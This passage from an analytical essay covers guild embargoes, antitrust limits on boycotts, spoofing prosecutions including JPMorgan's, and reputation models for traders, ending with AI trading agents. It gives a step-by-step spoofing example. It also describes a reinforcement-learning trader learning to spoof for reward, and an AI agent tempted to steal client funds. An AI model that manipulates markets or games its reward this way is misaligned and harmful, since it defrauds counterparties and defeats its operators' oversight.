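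The sequence fits Greif's theory, but three embargoes of one city can't show that better enforcement made the difference. The grain shortage suggests another reason the embargo succeeded in 1360. Bruges could not easily replace what the Germans sold, so the Germans as a group were far from marginal, even with some smuggling.

### Disputes over the guilds

In *Institutions and European Trade* (2011), Ogilvie rejects the idea that guilds made the wider economy more efficient. She sees them as monopolies that enriched merchants and rulers at everyone else's expense. She and Dessí had already attacked the 1994 model directly in *Social Capital and Collusion*, where they point out that most merchant guilds were local bodies with privileges from their own rulers, and that only a minority traded abroad. They also argued that guilds made trade less safe by fighting one another, as the Pisans and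 Genoese did in Messina in 1129.

Dessí and Ogilvie's evidence on boycotts supports the view that size defeats punishment. A large trading centre usually had at least half a dozen foreign guilds, and when one stopped trading, the others tended to continue. Genoese and Venetian merchants kept trading with Sicily during a Pisan embargo in 1137, and merchants from smaller trading nations kept trading with Alexandria and Beirut during Venetian boycotts. Some merchants broke even the successful embargo of 1358, and the Flemish rulers later rewarded the chief embargo-breakers, Kampen and Nuremberg, with extensive privileges. They grant that a partial embargo could still hurt if the merchants imposing it controlled goods with no close substitute.

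They also describe cases in which force served the purpose that Greif assigns to boycotts. When the ruler of Ceuta confiscated Genoese goods in 1231, the Genoese fleet attacked him. Merchants backed by a navy did not need to organise an embargo, much as a cheated investor with an effective regulator does not need to organise other investors.

*The Political Economy of Merchant Guilds* (Dessí and Ogilvie, 2004) offers a different explanation of why rulers welcomed guilds. A ruler could not observe how good local trade was in a given year, so his tax collectors could falsely report a bad year and keep the difference. A guild of merchants could pool enough money to pay him in advance for a monopoly. The ruler then received the full value of the tax without relying on collectors, and under the conditions Dessí and Ogilvie find most realistic, consumers paid for it through higher prices. This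 explanation does not contradict Proposition 4.1, which concerns what scattered victims can achieve. But it gives a reason to doubt that organising the victims would solve the problem, because an organisation strong enough to punish a dominant party may do better by sharing that party's profits. Greif himself describes how the Hansa, once secure, used its power to crush competing merchants.

Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, accept that merchants who act separately cannot sustain the efficient volume of trade, but they dispute how guilds disciplined their members. The Hansa only once expelled a town, Bremen, for refusing to join an embargo, and Bremen's merchants traded successfully outside the league for the next 74 years. When the Prussian towns stayed out of an embargo of Flanders in 1388, the league chose not to expel them.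 Ogilvie likewise found little evidence that guilds could discipline members by ostracising them.

Von der Fehr and Harbord argue that demands for compensation held boycotts together. In their version, the guild stays away only until the city pays the victims. If the city in the example had cheated 1% of merchants, paying about 0.00105 in the next period would cancel its gain from cheating and restore trade worth 0.1 per period to the city. A lone merchant trading during the embargo could offer almost nothing by comparison, so the city would do better to rob him and then settle with the guild. Merchants expect this, so even the majority who are owed no compensation stay away out of self-interest, and the guild does not need to threaten them.

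This repairs the weak point in Greif's equilibrium, because the city can now end the embargo and so has a reason to prefer the guild to those who defy it. Guilds did make such demands. The embargo of 1388 ended in 1392 with Bruges paying 11,100 Flemish pounds for confiscated German goods. But the theory predicts that cities will rob embargo-breakers, whereas Flanders gave them privileges in 1360 and granted the Prussian towns concessions after 1388. The theory also doesn't easily explain the embargoes that collapsed. Cologne ignored one against England in 1435, and in 1451 it openly kept selling wine to Flanders. One of the authors' examples of successful compensation is Tabriz, whose ruler promised in 1344 to repay the Genoese merchants he had robbed. By Greif's account, the merchants flocked back and the ruler let them be robbed again, with losses of 200,000 lire and many dead.

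The historians and economists disagree about what guilds were for and how they kept order, but their evidence points to the same difficulty. Victims who are easy to replace can punish mistreatment only if many others leave with them, and those others often have good reasons to stay.

### What could play the guild's part today

A modern substitute for the guild would have to detect cheating, tell other counterparties, and give them a reason not to resume trading with the cheater too soon. Sharing information may be enough in some markets. Milgrom, North and Weingast show that even where any two people rarely meet, a person's reputation in the whole group can keep that person honest with each member. For a dominant trader, the group would have to include many counterparties the trader had treated well.

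A clearing house comes closest to a guild's power. It stands between buyer and seller and guarantees that both get what they are owed, so a trader shut out of it loses access to everyone who trades through it. Individual counterparties cannot quietly resume trading with the excluded trader there. But a clearing house is mainly concerned with whether its members can pay their debts. A trader that overcharges small clients but always posts its collateral on time is a good member by that standard, and it may also pay a large share of the fees. Exchanges that police their own members face a similar conflict.

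Dealer associations can write standard contracts and spread information about bad practice, but they can take less away from a disobedient member than a guild that controlled trade in his home town could. Dealers may also want a dominant rival gone whether or not it has cheated anyone.

Large investors may need less organisation. Greif notes that each Italian city was large enough to matter in the ports where it traded, so it could protect its own merchants without help from the others. A pension fund that supplied 10% of a dealer's profit might be in the same position, but its size would not necessarily protect anyone else. After 1280 Bruges treated the well-organised foreigners properly but went on abusing the Germans. A dealer could likewise give its largest clients good prices while cheating the rest.

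Investors who agree to boycott a trader may break the law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements not to deal with someone. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of dressmakers who refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Much like a medieval guild, the group inspected shops, held tribunals, audited its members' books and fined those who supplied a blacklisted shop. The Court added that the boycott would have been illegal even if copying the designs had been against the law.

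Later decisions left more room for joint action. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court held that a buying cooperative did not automatically break the law by expelling a member. It would treat an expulsion more harshly if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that firms needed to compete. A clearing house able to seriously hurt a dominant trader would probably fit that description. Customers who jointly boycotted a trader until it lowered its fees would also be at legal risk. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court ruled against lawyers who had together refused new court-appointed cases until their pay rose.

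Financial regulation can protect some collective refusals to deal from antitrust law, if the body that orders them follows a fair procedure. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer. The Court held the exchange liable because it had given him neither an explanation nor a hearing.

Antitrust law generally lets each customer decide independently to stop dealing with a trader, even if thousands of others read the same news and do the same. But a customer that the trader has always treated well, and that expects this to continue, may have no reason of its own to leave.

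## The case that law does the restraining: spoofing prosecutions

On an electronic exchange, even the counterparties a trader has cheated may be unable to avoid that trader afterward, because they do not know whose orders they traded against. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Gregg Smith* (2025), a federal appeals ruling on three metals traders, trading is anonymous on Globex, the platform of the Chicago exchange operator CME. The exchange and the regulator can still trace an order to whoever sent it. Supporters of the third view conclude that nearly all the restraint on such exchanges comes from the threat of detection and penalties.

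### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a manipulation would earn a trader $10 million, and the trader puts the chance of detection at 10%. Manipulation then pays unless the total penalty, including the return of the gain, exceeds $100 million. Halving the chance of detection doubles the penalty needed to deter the trader.

Delay raises the required penalty further. If the authorities take ten years to bring a case and the trader discounts at 8% a year, each dollar of the fine counts for 46 cents when the trader decides whether to cheat, so the penalty would have to be about $216 million.

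A dominant trader's size weakens the threat of a boycott, but it can make legal threats more credible because fines are easier to enforce. A court cannot collect $100 million from someone who has $5 million, whereas a dominant trader usually has the money, a known address and a licence it could lose.

### How spoofing works

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the orders waiting to trade at each price. Suppose a trader wants to sell 20 lots of silver at $19.97 an ounce, but buyers are offering only $19.96. The trader adds a buy order for 100 lots at $19.96 that it does not want filled.

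| | Lots waiting to buy at $19.96 | Lots waiting to sell at $19.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the spoof order | 20 | 20 |
| While the spoof order is in the book | 120 | 20 |
| After the sale and the cancellation | 20 | 0 |

Other traders see six times as much demand as supply and expect the price to rise, so one of them buys at $19.97 while that price is still available. The spoofer then cancels the large order. One lot of silver is 5,000 ounces, so the extra cent is worth $1,000 on 20 lots.

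The trader's own orders in this example match real ones described in a settlement between JPMorgan and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase & Co* (2020), a trader at the bank placed these two orders on December 10, 2013. His sale began to fill one millisecond after the large order appeared, and he cancelled the large order in less than a second. No human reacts in a millisecond, so the first buyer was almost certainly a computer program. He had entered the sale as an iceberg order, which showed the market only five of the 20 lots at a time. Exchanges offer iceberg orders so that large traders can limit their price impact.

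US law made spoofing hard to punish before 2010. To prove manipulation, the CFTC had to show that a trader could influence prices, that the price was artificial, that the trader had caused the artificial price, and that the trader had intended to. In more than thirty years, it won only one fully contested manipulation case. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 explicitly banned spoofing and defined it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Prosecutors using this ban do not have to show that the price was artificial.

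Spoofing was already unlawful before the ban took effect in July 2011. CME's rules prohibited deceptive orders, though without using the word "spoofing", and the Seventh Circuit holds that spoofing also breaks older fraud laws. Christopher Jordan, one of the three traders in the 2025 ruling, was convicted of fraud for trades he made no later than August 2010.

### Two individuals and a trading firm

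Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the ban, was a small trader who ran Panther Energy Trading in New Jersey. He had a programmer write software that he used for about ten weeks in the autumn of 2011. It traded everything from gold to soybeans and made about $1.4 million. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy". On CME's exchanges, 36% of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. In 2013 he paid the CFTC $2.8 million, half of which was his profit. A Chicago jury convicted him in November 2015, a judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in 2017.

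Navinder Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from his parents' house in west London. He had little capital by Wall Street standards, but his orders sometimes made up a fifth or more of all the sell orders in the book, which made him look like a huge seller to other traders. He spoofed for about five years, until 2014, and carried on after CME staff questioned his cancelled orders. A day trader in Chicago spotted the pattern in recorded market data and took it to the CFTC as a whistleblower. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, and the CFTC's judgment came to $38.6 million, including the $12.9 million he had gained. He had lost much of his money in bad investments by then. A judge sentenced him in 2020 to a year of home confinement, after he had spent four months in jail and helped prosecutors.

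Tower Research Capital, founded in 1998, was a large high-speed trading firm with years of future business to protect. Three of its traders spoofed share-index futures thousands of times between March 2012 and December 2013. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay $67.5 million, including the $10.5 million it had gained and $32.6 million to compensate other traders. It was the largest spoofing settlement until JPMorgan's in 2020.

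### JPMorgan

JPMorgan was the biggest bank in the United States and traded in the same markets every day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Agrees To Pay $920 Million*, its precious-metals traders spoofed tens of thousands of times between 2008 and 2016, and its Treasury traders did so thousands of times. Fortune (2020) reported from the court filings that 15 traders took part. The CFTC put the bank's gain at $172.0 million and the losses to others at $311.7 million. The bank paid both amounts plus a penalty of about $436 million, for a total of $920 million. It earned $29.1 billion in 2020, so the settlement cost it less than two weeks' profit.

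The bank's own controls did not stop the spoofing. Its compliance manual prohibited the practice, but until 2014 its surveillance system could not effectively detect it. The bank then bought a better tool, but the spoofing continued until 2016. According to the CFTC, the bank had warnings from internal alerts, inquiries by CME and the CFTC, and allegations by one of its own traders. Early in the investigation, the bank answered some of the CFTC's requests so poorly that it misled investigators.

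The traders were senior. Michael Nowak ran the bank's global precious-metals desk, and Gregg Smith was its head gold trader in New York. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former J.P. Morgan Precious Metals Traders Sentenced to Prison* calls them "some of the most powerful traders in the worldwide precious metals markets". At their trial, a finance expert analysed 100 trading episodes:

| | Share of genuine orders filled | Share of spoof orders filled |
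|---|---|---|
| Smith | 79.11% | 0.18% |
| Nowak | 90.11% | 0.22% |

Smith got two years in prison and a $50,000 fine, and Nowak got a year and a day and a $35,000 fine. A separate jury convicted Jordan. Two other traders from the desk, John Edmonds and Christian Trunz, had pleaded guilty and testified against Smith and Nowak. Edmonds said he saw them spoof at least several times a day and that they had taught him how.

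All three convicted traders appealed. They argued that the people who traded with them got exactly the contracts they paid for, so nobody had been defrauded. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in August 2025. It relied on a Supreme Court decision from earlier that year, which held that a material lie that tricks someone into handing over money or property is enough for fraud. The CFTC's civil suit against Smith and Nowak ended that December with consent judgments. FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end* reports that Smith has to pay $200,000.

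### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

US authorities have continued to bring spoofing cases, although the recent ones involve much smaller traders. *This Medical Resident's "Fast Trading" Strategy Just Cost Him Over $500K* (Chmiel, 2025) describes a California man accused of making nearly $374,000 by spoofing shares outside normal trading hours through the accounts of friends and relatives. In June 2026 Mingran Wang, the founder of a small investment firm, pleaded guilty to fraud. The SEC (2026) alleged that from 2021 to 2024 he had spoofed more than 150 thinly traded American depositary receipts, which are US-traded certificates for foreign shares. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the criminal case involves more than 3,000 instances of spoofing and a forfeiture of more than $1.3 million, or roughly $400 an instance. Wang also faces up to five years in prison (Appel, 2026, *Hedge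 fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing*). Someone with modest savings can place orders large enough to move the price of a security that hardly trades.

The table compares traders' gains with what they had to pay. Leaving aside prison, legal costs and delay, spoofing would have looked profitable to a trader who thought the chance of detection was below the figure in the last column.

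| Case | Gain | Total to pay | Chance of detection at which the two cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical resident, 2025 | $0.37 million | just over $0.5 million | about 75% |
| Coscia (CFTC settlement) | $1.4 million | $2.8 million | 50% |
| Sarao (CFTC judgment) | $12.9 million | $38.6 million | 33% |
| JPMorgan | $172.0 million | $920 million | 19% |
| Tower | $10.5 million | $67.5 million | 16% |

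The true break-even chances are probably higher, because the authorities can count only the gains they can trace. Financial penalties alone would therefore have been a weak deterrent for the individuals, but they also risked prison. A firm cannot go to prison. Its shareholders pay the fine, while the traders who took the risk may have collected years of bonuses.

In February 2025 the CFTC's enforcement staff offered to cut penalties by up to 55% for firms that reported their own violations and cooperated fully, which weakens the punishment but may raise the chance of detection. In September 2026, Newsroom America reported, the CFTC approved a rule that sets whistleblower awards of $5 million or less at 30% unless it finds reasons to pay less. The rule gives people like the trader who spotted Sarao more reason to come forward.

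Expected penalties also depend on whether the government keeps pursuing its cases. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Enforcers Ease Up on Fraudsters After Trump Criminal Pardons* reports that the SEC quickly dropped civil suits against three people after President Trump granted them clemency, although clemency does not cancel civil liability. None of the three suits involved spoofing. Prosecutors still take manipulation to trial, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme* shows. But a well-connected trader might now expect a smaller penalty than the statutes suggest.

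### What the cases show about reputation

JPMorgan had as much future business to protect as almost any firm in the world, and its traders still spoofed for eight years. The bank's relationships with its clients may even have encouraged them. On December 12, 2011, a trader spoofed the silver market to help sell 1.6 million ounces for a hedge fund, a client of one of the bank's salesmen. In 2009 another salesman learned that a trader was placing buy orders to get a sale filled, and he replied with thanks. Spoofing could get a client a better price from strangers the bank would never identify, and a pleased client is more likely to come back.

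The people who complained were mostly other professionals. CME began investigating Smith after a market participant complained. A hedge fund operator and two metals traders sued JPMorgan over spoofing in 2015 (Abdel-Qader, 2020, *JPMorgan Pays $920 Million to Settle Long-Running Spoofing Probes*). The Seventh Circuit does not mention anyone who stopped trading because of Smith or Nowak. Traders on Globex could have avoided the two men's orders only by leaving the market.

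Supporters of the first view can fairly answer that these cases do not test reputation, because counterparties on Globex did not know who had cheated them. But the bank also had a stake in the market, which anonymity does not remove, and that did not stop its traders either. Perhaps they thought the damage to the market was too small to matter, or cared more about that year's bonus than about how the bank would do over the next decade.

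Anonymity did not cause all of the bank's misconduct. In May 2015 it pleaded guilty to a conspiracy in the currency market, where dealers mostly know their clients by name. Clients could see who had quoted them a price, but not the private chat room where dealers from rival banks coordinated their trading.

The cases also fit poorly with the third view. The bank's traders kept spoofing for about five years after the ban took effect. On June 22, 2016, more than seven months after Coscia's conviction, one of them placed eight buy orders for platinum that he did not want filled, so he could sell at a better price. A ban has little effect if traders do not expect anyone to enforce it. But the traders took notice when enforcement seemed close. After compliance staff warned them to stop because regulators were looking into spoofing, a colleague heard Smith say, "There goes the business." The bank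 later dismissed those involved and hired hundreds of compliance officers.

Court records also give a biased picture of how often reputation fails. They omit trading desks that never spoofed because they feared losing clients, as well as those that spoofed and escaped detection. Convictions can show that a valuable reputation and the expectation of trading for years are not enough to prevent manipulation on an anonymous exchange, but they cannot show what share of large traders behave well, or why.

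### Exchanges as police

The exchange can see which firm placed each order, and its income depends on traders' confidence. In 1986 Frank Easterbrook, who later sat on the panel that heard Smith's appeal, argued that futures exchanges have good reason to control manipulation themselves, because traders who lose money to manipulators trade less or go to a rival exchange. His argument applies the idea of a stake in the market to the exchange as well as to the trader.

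In *The Self-Regulation of Commodity Exchanges* (1995), the economist Craig Pirrong examined how American exchanges had dealt with corners before federal regulation, and found that the exchanges did little to prevent corners. Their incentives were mixed, because some voting members profited from them, while the farmers, processors and consumers whom corners hurt had no vote on the exchange's rules. An exchange could also lose trade if it interfered too often with its largest members.

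Modern exchanges have more reason to act, because a regulator supervises them. CME and ICE, another exchange operator, conducted inquiries alongside the CFTC's 2020 case against ARB Trading, a smaller firm that paid a $445,000 penalty for spoofing. CME's investigator concluded that Smith had spoofed, and his report became evidence at the trial. But CME's rules prohibited such orders throughout the eight years that JPMorgan's traders placed them.

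A dominant trader would make the conflict worse. Exchanges earn a fee on each contract, so suspending a trader that takes part in 40% of all trades would put the fees on those trades at risk. Other traders might also find it harder to buy and sell without it. An exchange might therefore punish small offenders promptly but hesitate to punish the one that does the most damage.

### When nobody intended it

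US spoofing law depends on what a trader intended when placing an order. Cancelling orders is legal and very common, because traders change their minds as prices move. The Seventh Circuit explains that someone willing to trade under certain conditions lacks the intent to cancel that the law requires. A dealer can therefore place a hundred orders and cancel 99 when the price moves without breaking the law. A spoofer's orders might look exactly the same in the exchange's records.

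Prosecutors can often find evidence of what a human trader was thinking. Smith complained when somebody traded against one of his spoof orders, and once threw his glasses at the screen. Before a compliance review, Nowak coached Trunz to remember that they had intended to trade every order. Coscia used a program, but he had told a programmer what he wanted it to do.

A reinforcement-learning program may learn the same behaviour even if its developers never thought about spoofing. If the program is rewarded for profit, and it makes more profit when it places large orders and soon cancels them, training makes it do so more often. Nobody can cross-examine the program about its purpose, and it may have learned only an estimate of how much reward follows each action.

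Such an estimate can miss a distinction that Ashton draws in *What criminal and civil law tell us about safe RL* (2021): it is legal to buy a share because you believe its price will rise, but not if you expect it to rise only because you are buying. A program that learns "buy now, sell in a minute" may earn the same reward in both cases. It cannot learn the difference unless its developers make it separate its own price impact from other price changes. Ashton notes that algorithms are subject to the same laws as other traders, and asks how to train one to trade well without manipulating the market.

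A court might infer intent from the pattern of trades, as juries already do. The expert in Smith's trial said that there was no "economically rational" reason for his pattern if he wanted the large orders to trade. But a jury that hears this is drawing a conclusion about a person's mind. In a simulation in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), a manipulator earned less from its trades and much more from a benchmark (a published reference price) that those trades moved. A human trader's lower trading profits would suggest a hidden motive, but a program's might show only that its developers had included the benchmark profit in its reward.

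Prosecutors could get around this problem by relying on what the operator knows. Suppose a firm discovers that its program fills 80% of its small orders and 0.2% of its large ones, understands why, and leaves it running. Prosecutors could argue that the firm has adopted the program's behaviour as its own. Saying that it thought this was legal would not help the firm. Jordan told the FBI that he had not thought he was doing anything wrong, and the Seventh Circuit held that this was irrelevant to whether he had committed fraud. But a rule based on knowledge gives firms a reason not to look closely at how their programs make money.

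Other rules require less proof of intent, or none. A CFTC regulation against manipulative schemes covers reckless as well as intentional conduct, so the agency could pursue a firm that ignored an obvious risk. The CFTC can also penalise a registered firm for failing to supervise its trading diligently, as it did with JPMorgan's securities arm, without proving that the firm itself meant to deceive anyone. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A European regulator can therefore act on the effect of a program's orders without proving intent.

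If the authorities must prove intent, a larger penalty is needed to deter manipulation. Suppose they have a 10% chance of detecting an AI trader's manipulation, but can prove that somebody intended it in only half the cases they detect. The trader's chance of a penalty is then 5%, and the penalty needed to deter a $10 million gain rises from $100 million to $200 million. Prison, which did much to deter individual spoofers, would no longer be a threat unless prosecutors could prove a case against a particular person.

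Rules that block suspicious orders could avoid some of this difficulty. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of oversight for AI in finance. Software beside each model would enforce limits within milliseconds, the firm would run further checks, regulators' own AI agents would look for harmful patterns across firms, and independent auditors would inspect the results. The paper argues that present methods, which often validate a model once and review it periodically, do not suit systems that keep learning. Under its plan, software could stop a spoofing pattern before anyone had to decide whose intention it was. But the trading firm would host and maintain the first two layers, and JPMorgan's traders spoofed for two years while the bank had its own surveillance alerts in place.

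## Whether counterparties can identify and remember the offender

Reputation could do little to stop JPMorgan's spoofers, because the people who traded against them did not know whom to avoid. A bad reputation forms only if counterparties notice the cheating, connect it to a particular trader, and can find a record of it when they next decide whether to deal. The three views first differ over these conditions. The reputation theorems assume they hold, while the case for law depends on exchanges and regulators being able to see cheating that customers cannot.

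| Market | Can a counterparty see the act? | Does it know who did it? | Does the record last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous order book | It sees orders and prices, but not what lies behind them | No, though the exchange can find out | The exchange keeps one, but customers cannot look up a trader |
| Dealer market | It sees its own prices, but rarely anyone else's | Yes | Only in each client's files and memory |
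| Blockchain market | Yes, every settled transaction is public | It knows the address, but often not the owner | Yes, but only for that address |

A dealer market is most like a merchant selling cloth, because clients know who they are trading with. But a client who doesn't know what others paid may be unable to tell a bad price from a fair one. A blockchain is a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter. Anyone can look up what an address has done, but its owner can easily open another one. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent* that a public history does not by itself make anyone accountable.

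A short record can be enough. In the work on short memories described earlier, Pei also found that a longer record can weaken punishment. Suppose a firm cheats in every tenth trade, and customers can see how many of its last ten trades were dishonest but not which ones. A customer who sees one bad trade knows that the firm is not the honest type, but puts the chance of being cheated this time at only about 10%. The customer is willing to take that risk, so the firm keeps cheating.

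### Erasing the record

Online sellers can bribe unhappy customers to delete a bad review, or threaten to sue them. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a firm that can pay, after each round of the product-choice game, to erase the record of what it has just done. Customers see the entries that remain, but not how many the firm has erased or how long it has been in business. The firm is either an honest type that always supplies high quality and never erases anything, or an opportunist that does whatever is most profitable.

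If erasing costs less than supplying high quality, and firms stay in business long enough, an opportunist earns little more than its minmax payoff in every equilibrium, even if nearly all firms are honest. With the payoffs used earlier, a δ of 0.99 and an erasing cost half that of high quality, an opportunist averages at most 1.005 per round. If it could not erase anything, it would be guaranteed at least 1.88, even with a starting reputation of 1%.

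The proof combines two forces. The first limits how long an opportunistic firm will keep behaving well. The firm can always supply low quality, erase the entry and keep its existing record, so it pays for high quality only if one more good entry makes customers noticeably more likely to trust it. In the example, each good entry has to raise the chance of trust by at least about a quarter of a percentage point. That chance cannot exceed 100%, so the firm will add at most about 400 good entries.

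The other force makes customers slow to believe a good record. The first bad entry would normally expose an opportunist, but erasing can leave an opportunist with a record as clean as an honest firm's, though shorter, because an honest firm adds an entry every round. The longer firms typically last, the more entries customers want to see. If firms typically last 100,000 rounds, customers expect most honest firms to have thousands of entries, so a clean record of 400 does little to reassure them.

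Eventually customers want more good entries on a firm's record than any opportunist is willing to add. In the only equilibria left, some opportunists give up at the start, supplying low quality and leaving it on the record, which makes the remaining clean records more convincing. A firm that gives up earns its minmax payoff from then on. Opportunists choose this only if no other strategy earns them more, so an opportunist's payoff cannot be much higher than the minmax payoff.

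Pei's result shows that a firm's power to erase its records destroys the value of reputation to the firm itself, so it is not evidence that tampering is profitable. Even an honest firm with the same costs earns no more than the opportunist. Showing customers only part of a firm's record can help the firm only if honest firms are so common that customers would trust one with no record. Customers do trust longer records more, and opportunists still build reputations, but they gain almost nothing overall from doing so.

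A patient trader has a reason to want a record of its conduct that it cannot alter, such as one that an exchange keeps. This reason is weaker for a dominant trader whose customers have to deal with it whether they trust it or not. But erasing evidence of an offense costs more when there are more witnesses. A trader that moved a price against ten thousand people would have to pay most of them to keep quiet, which might cost more than treating them fairly.

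### Acts too small to notice

A permanent record is also of little use if cheating barely changes it. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, study games in which players see only noisy signals of what others did, such as a price. Two numbers, ε and γ, measure how much one player can affect the signal. A change in that player's action multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus at most γ. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, and ε and γ are small, no equilibrium can make a player give up a gain in any round larger than

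δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ).

The earlier condition for when cheating pays has the same form, with the loss L in place of ε + γ. Suppose everyone sees what a random 10 of 10,000 players did in each round. Then ε is 0 and γ is 0.001. If δ is 0.95, the threat of punishment cannot make anyone give up a gain of more than 0.019, or about 2% of the range of payoffs. As the number of players grows, they come closer and closer to treating each round as if it were the only one.

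Customers can benefit when offenders are hard to identify. In one of Pai and colleagues' examples, many firms choose how much to produce and see only a price that also depends on random demand. They cannot sustain a cartel, because no firm's extra output shows up clearly enough in the price for the others to punish it.

For very patient players, this limit is too loose to be useful. With δ at 0.9997, the limit in the example is about 3.3, more than the whole range of payoffs. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a tighter one for the gain that a player gives up on average:

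√(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff).

Detectability measures how much the signals change when the player cheats. The table uses this formula, sets δ to 0.9997, takes the largest possible variance, and assumes the signal has bell-shaped noise.

| How far cheating shifts the signal, relative to its usual random variation | Largest average gain a player can be made to give up |
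|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.29 |
| 10% | No limit |

A dominant trader seems to belong in the last row, since its orders move the price. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies one large player facing many small ones. If others observe the small players' actions with noise, the small players are the ones who become negligible as their number grows. The anti-folk theorem therefore undermines a boycott more than it frees the dominant trader from punishment. If nobody can tell whether one fund among ten thousand has joined a boycott, nobody can reward it for joining, but customers who stop trusting the trader out of self-interest don't need that reward.

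A large trader's cheating can still be hard to distinguish from its honest trading, because a trader with 40% of the volume moves prices every day for legitimate reasons. Suppose it worsens each customer's price by 1% of the usual random variation in such prices. It would take about 40,000 trades to tell this from bad luck with reasonable confidence. A dominant trader leaves more evidence than a small one, but that evidence is spread among many customers. A customer with 400 trades could not detect the cheating alone, but a hundred such customers could if they pooled their data.

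### New names

A trader can also leave its record behind by changing its name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem on the early internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate, while a player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 and the victim loses 1. Newcomers replace some of the players each round.

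If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, and players punish only those who misbehaved in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can come back in the next round as a newcomer, so treating all newcomers well would let cheats escape punishment. Established players therefore sometimes cheat newcomers who don't yet have a record, and anyone who changes names faces this treatment again.

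Newcomers who have done nothing wrong are also punished. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Players could wait to punish newcomers until somebody has cheated, but in a large group somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

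An entry fee can replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick note that even the best fee will often exclude some players and fail to deter the wealthiest. A fee large enough to deter a dominant trader would probably keep out the small rivals that give its customers an alternative.

"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks each player's identity and certifies one pseudonym per player for each market, using encryption so that it can't tell which pseudonym belongs to whom. A player who ruins that pseudonym's reputation cannot get another. A stock exchange could give trading firms permanent pseudonyms, so that customers could avoid a cheat without learning its name. Firms have good reasons to stay anonymous, since other traders can exploit a fund if they know it has to sell. But a pseudonym would not hide a dominant trader for long,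 because people could guess which firm was behind a pseudonym that made, say, 40% of all trades.

For the same reason, a dominant trader would find it hard to start again under a new name. It could more easily trade under many names at once and cheat only under the small ones.

A good reputation can also be worth more to a trader that cheats than to an honest one. In Gatta and colleagues' model, an AI agent with a better reputation attracts more business, which raises both its future fees and the amount it can steal. Suppose the agent earns a fee of 0.1% per period on the money it handles and could steal half of that money. With δ at 0.99, each extra dollar of business is worth 10 cents in present and future fees, but it lets the agent steal 50 cents. In this example, the temptation to cheat grows with the agent's reputation if reputation changes slowly.

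A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can offset this. In the example, the deposit would have to be at least 40 cents for each dollar of business, ignoring the cost of tying the money up. Honest agents would also bear that cost, and somebody would have to decide when an agent had cheated. The problem is most serious for traders that hold their clients' assets, because they can steal much more of each dollar of business than a dealer that can only worsen each price by a cent.

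### Who bears an AI trader's reputation

A firm can run a thousand copies of the same model, retrain it overnight, move it to a new account or sell it to another operator, so it is unclear whether a reputation belongs to the model, its developer or the firm that runs it. A trader's record helps counterparties predict its behavior, which depends largely on the model and its instructions. The record also deters cheating, but only if whoever profits from the cheating would lose from a bad record.

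| What the firm does | Does the old record still predict behaviour? | Does the firm still suffer for past cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs more copies | Mostly | Yes, if the copies share its name |
| Retrains the model | Perhaps not | Yes, if the record stays with the firm |
| Opens a new account | Yes, but counterparties cannot find it | No |
| Sells the agent with its name | Only if the buyer changes little | Only through a lower sale price |

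To deter cheating, the record of past cheating should be attached to the firm that uses the model. A firm might announce that it has retired the version that cheated, but a replacement trained to earn the same reward may also learn to cheat. A record attached to the model would give each firm less reason to behave, because if a hundred firms use the model and one lets it cheat, the other ninety-nine share the damage to the model's reputation. The developer would bear more of that damage, but may not control how each firm instructs the model.

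### Agent registries

ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. It gives each agent an identity token and lets clients post feedback, which they can revoke but not delete. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined about 173,000 registrations and 155,000 feedback records on three blockchains. Two-thirds of the agents with usable descriptions advertised trading or related financial services, mostly in text copied from a couple of templates.

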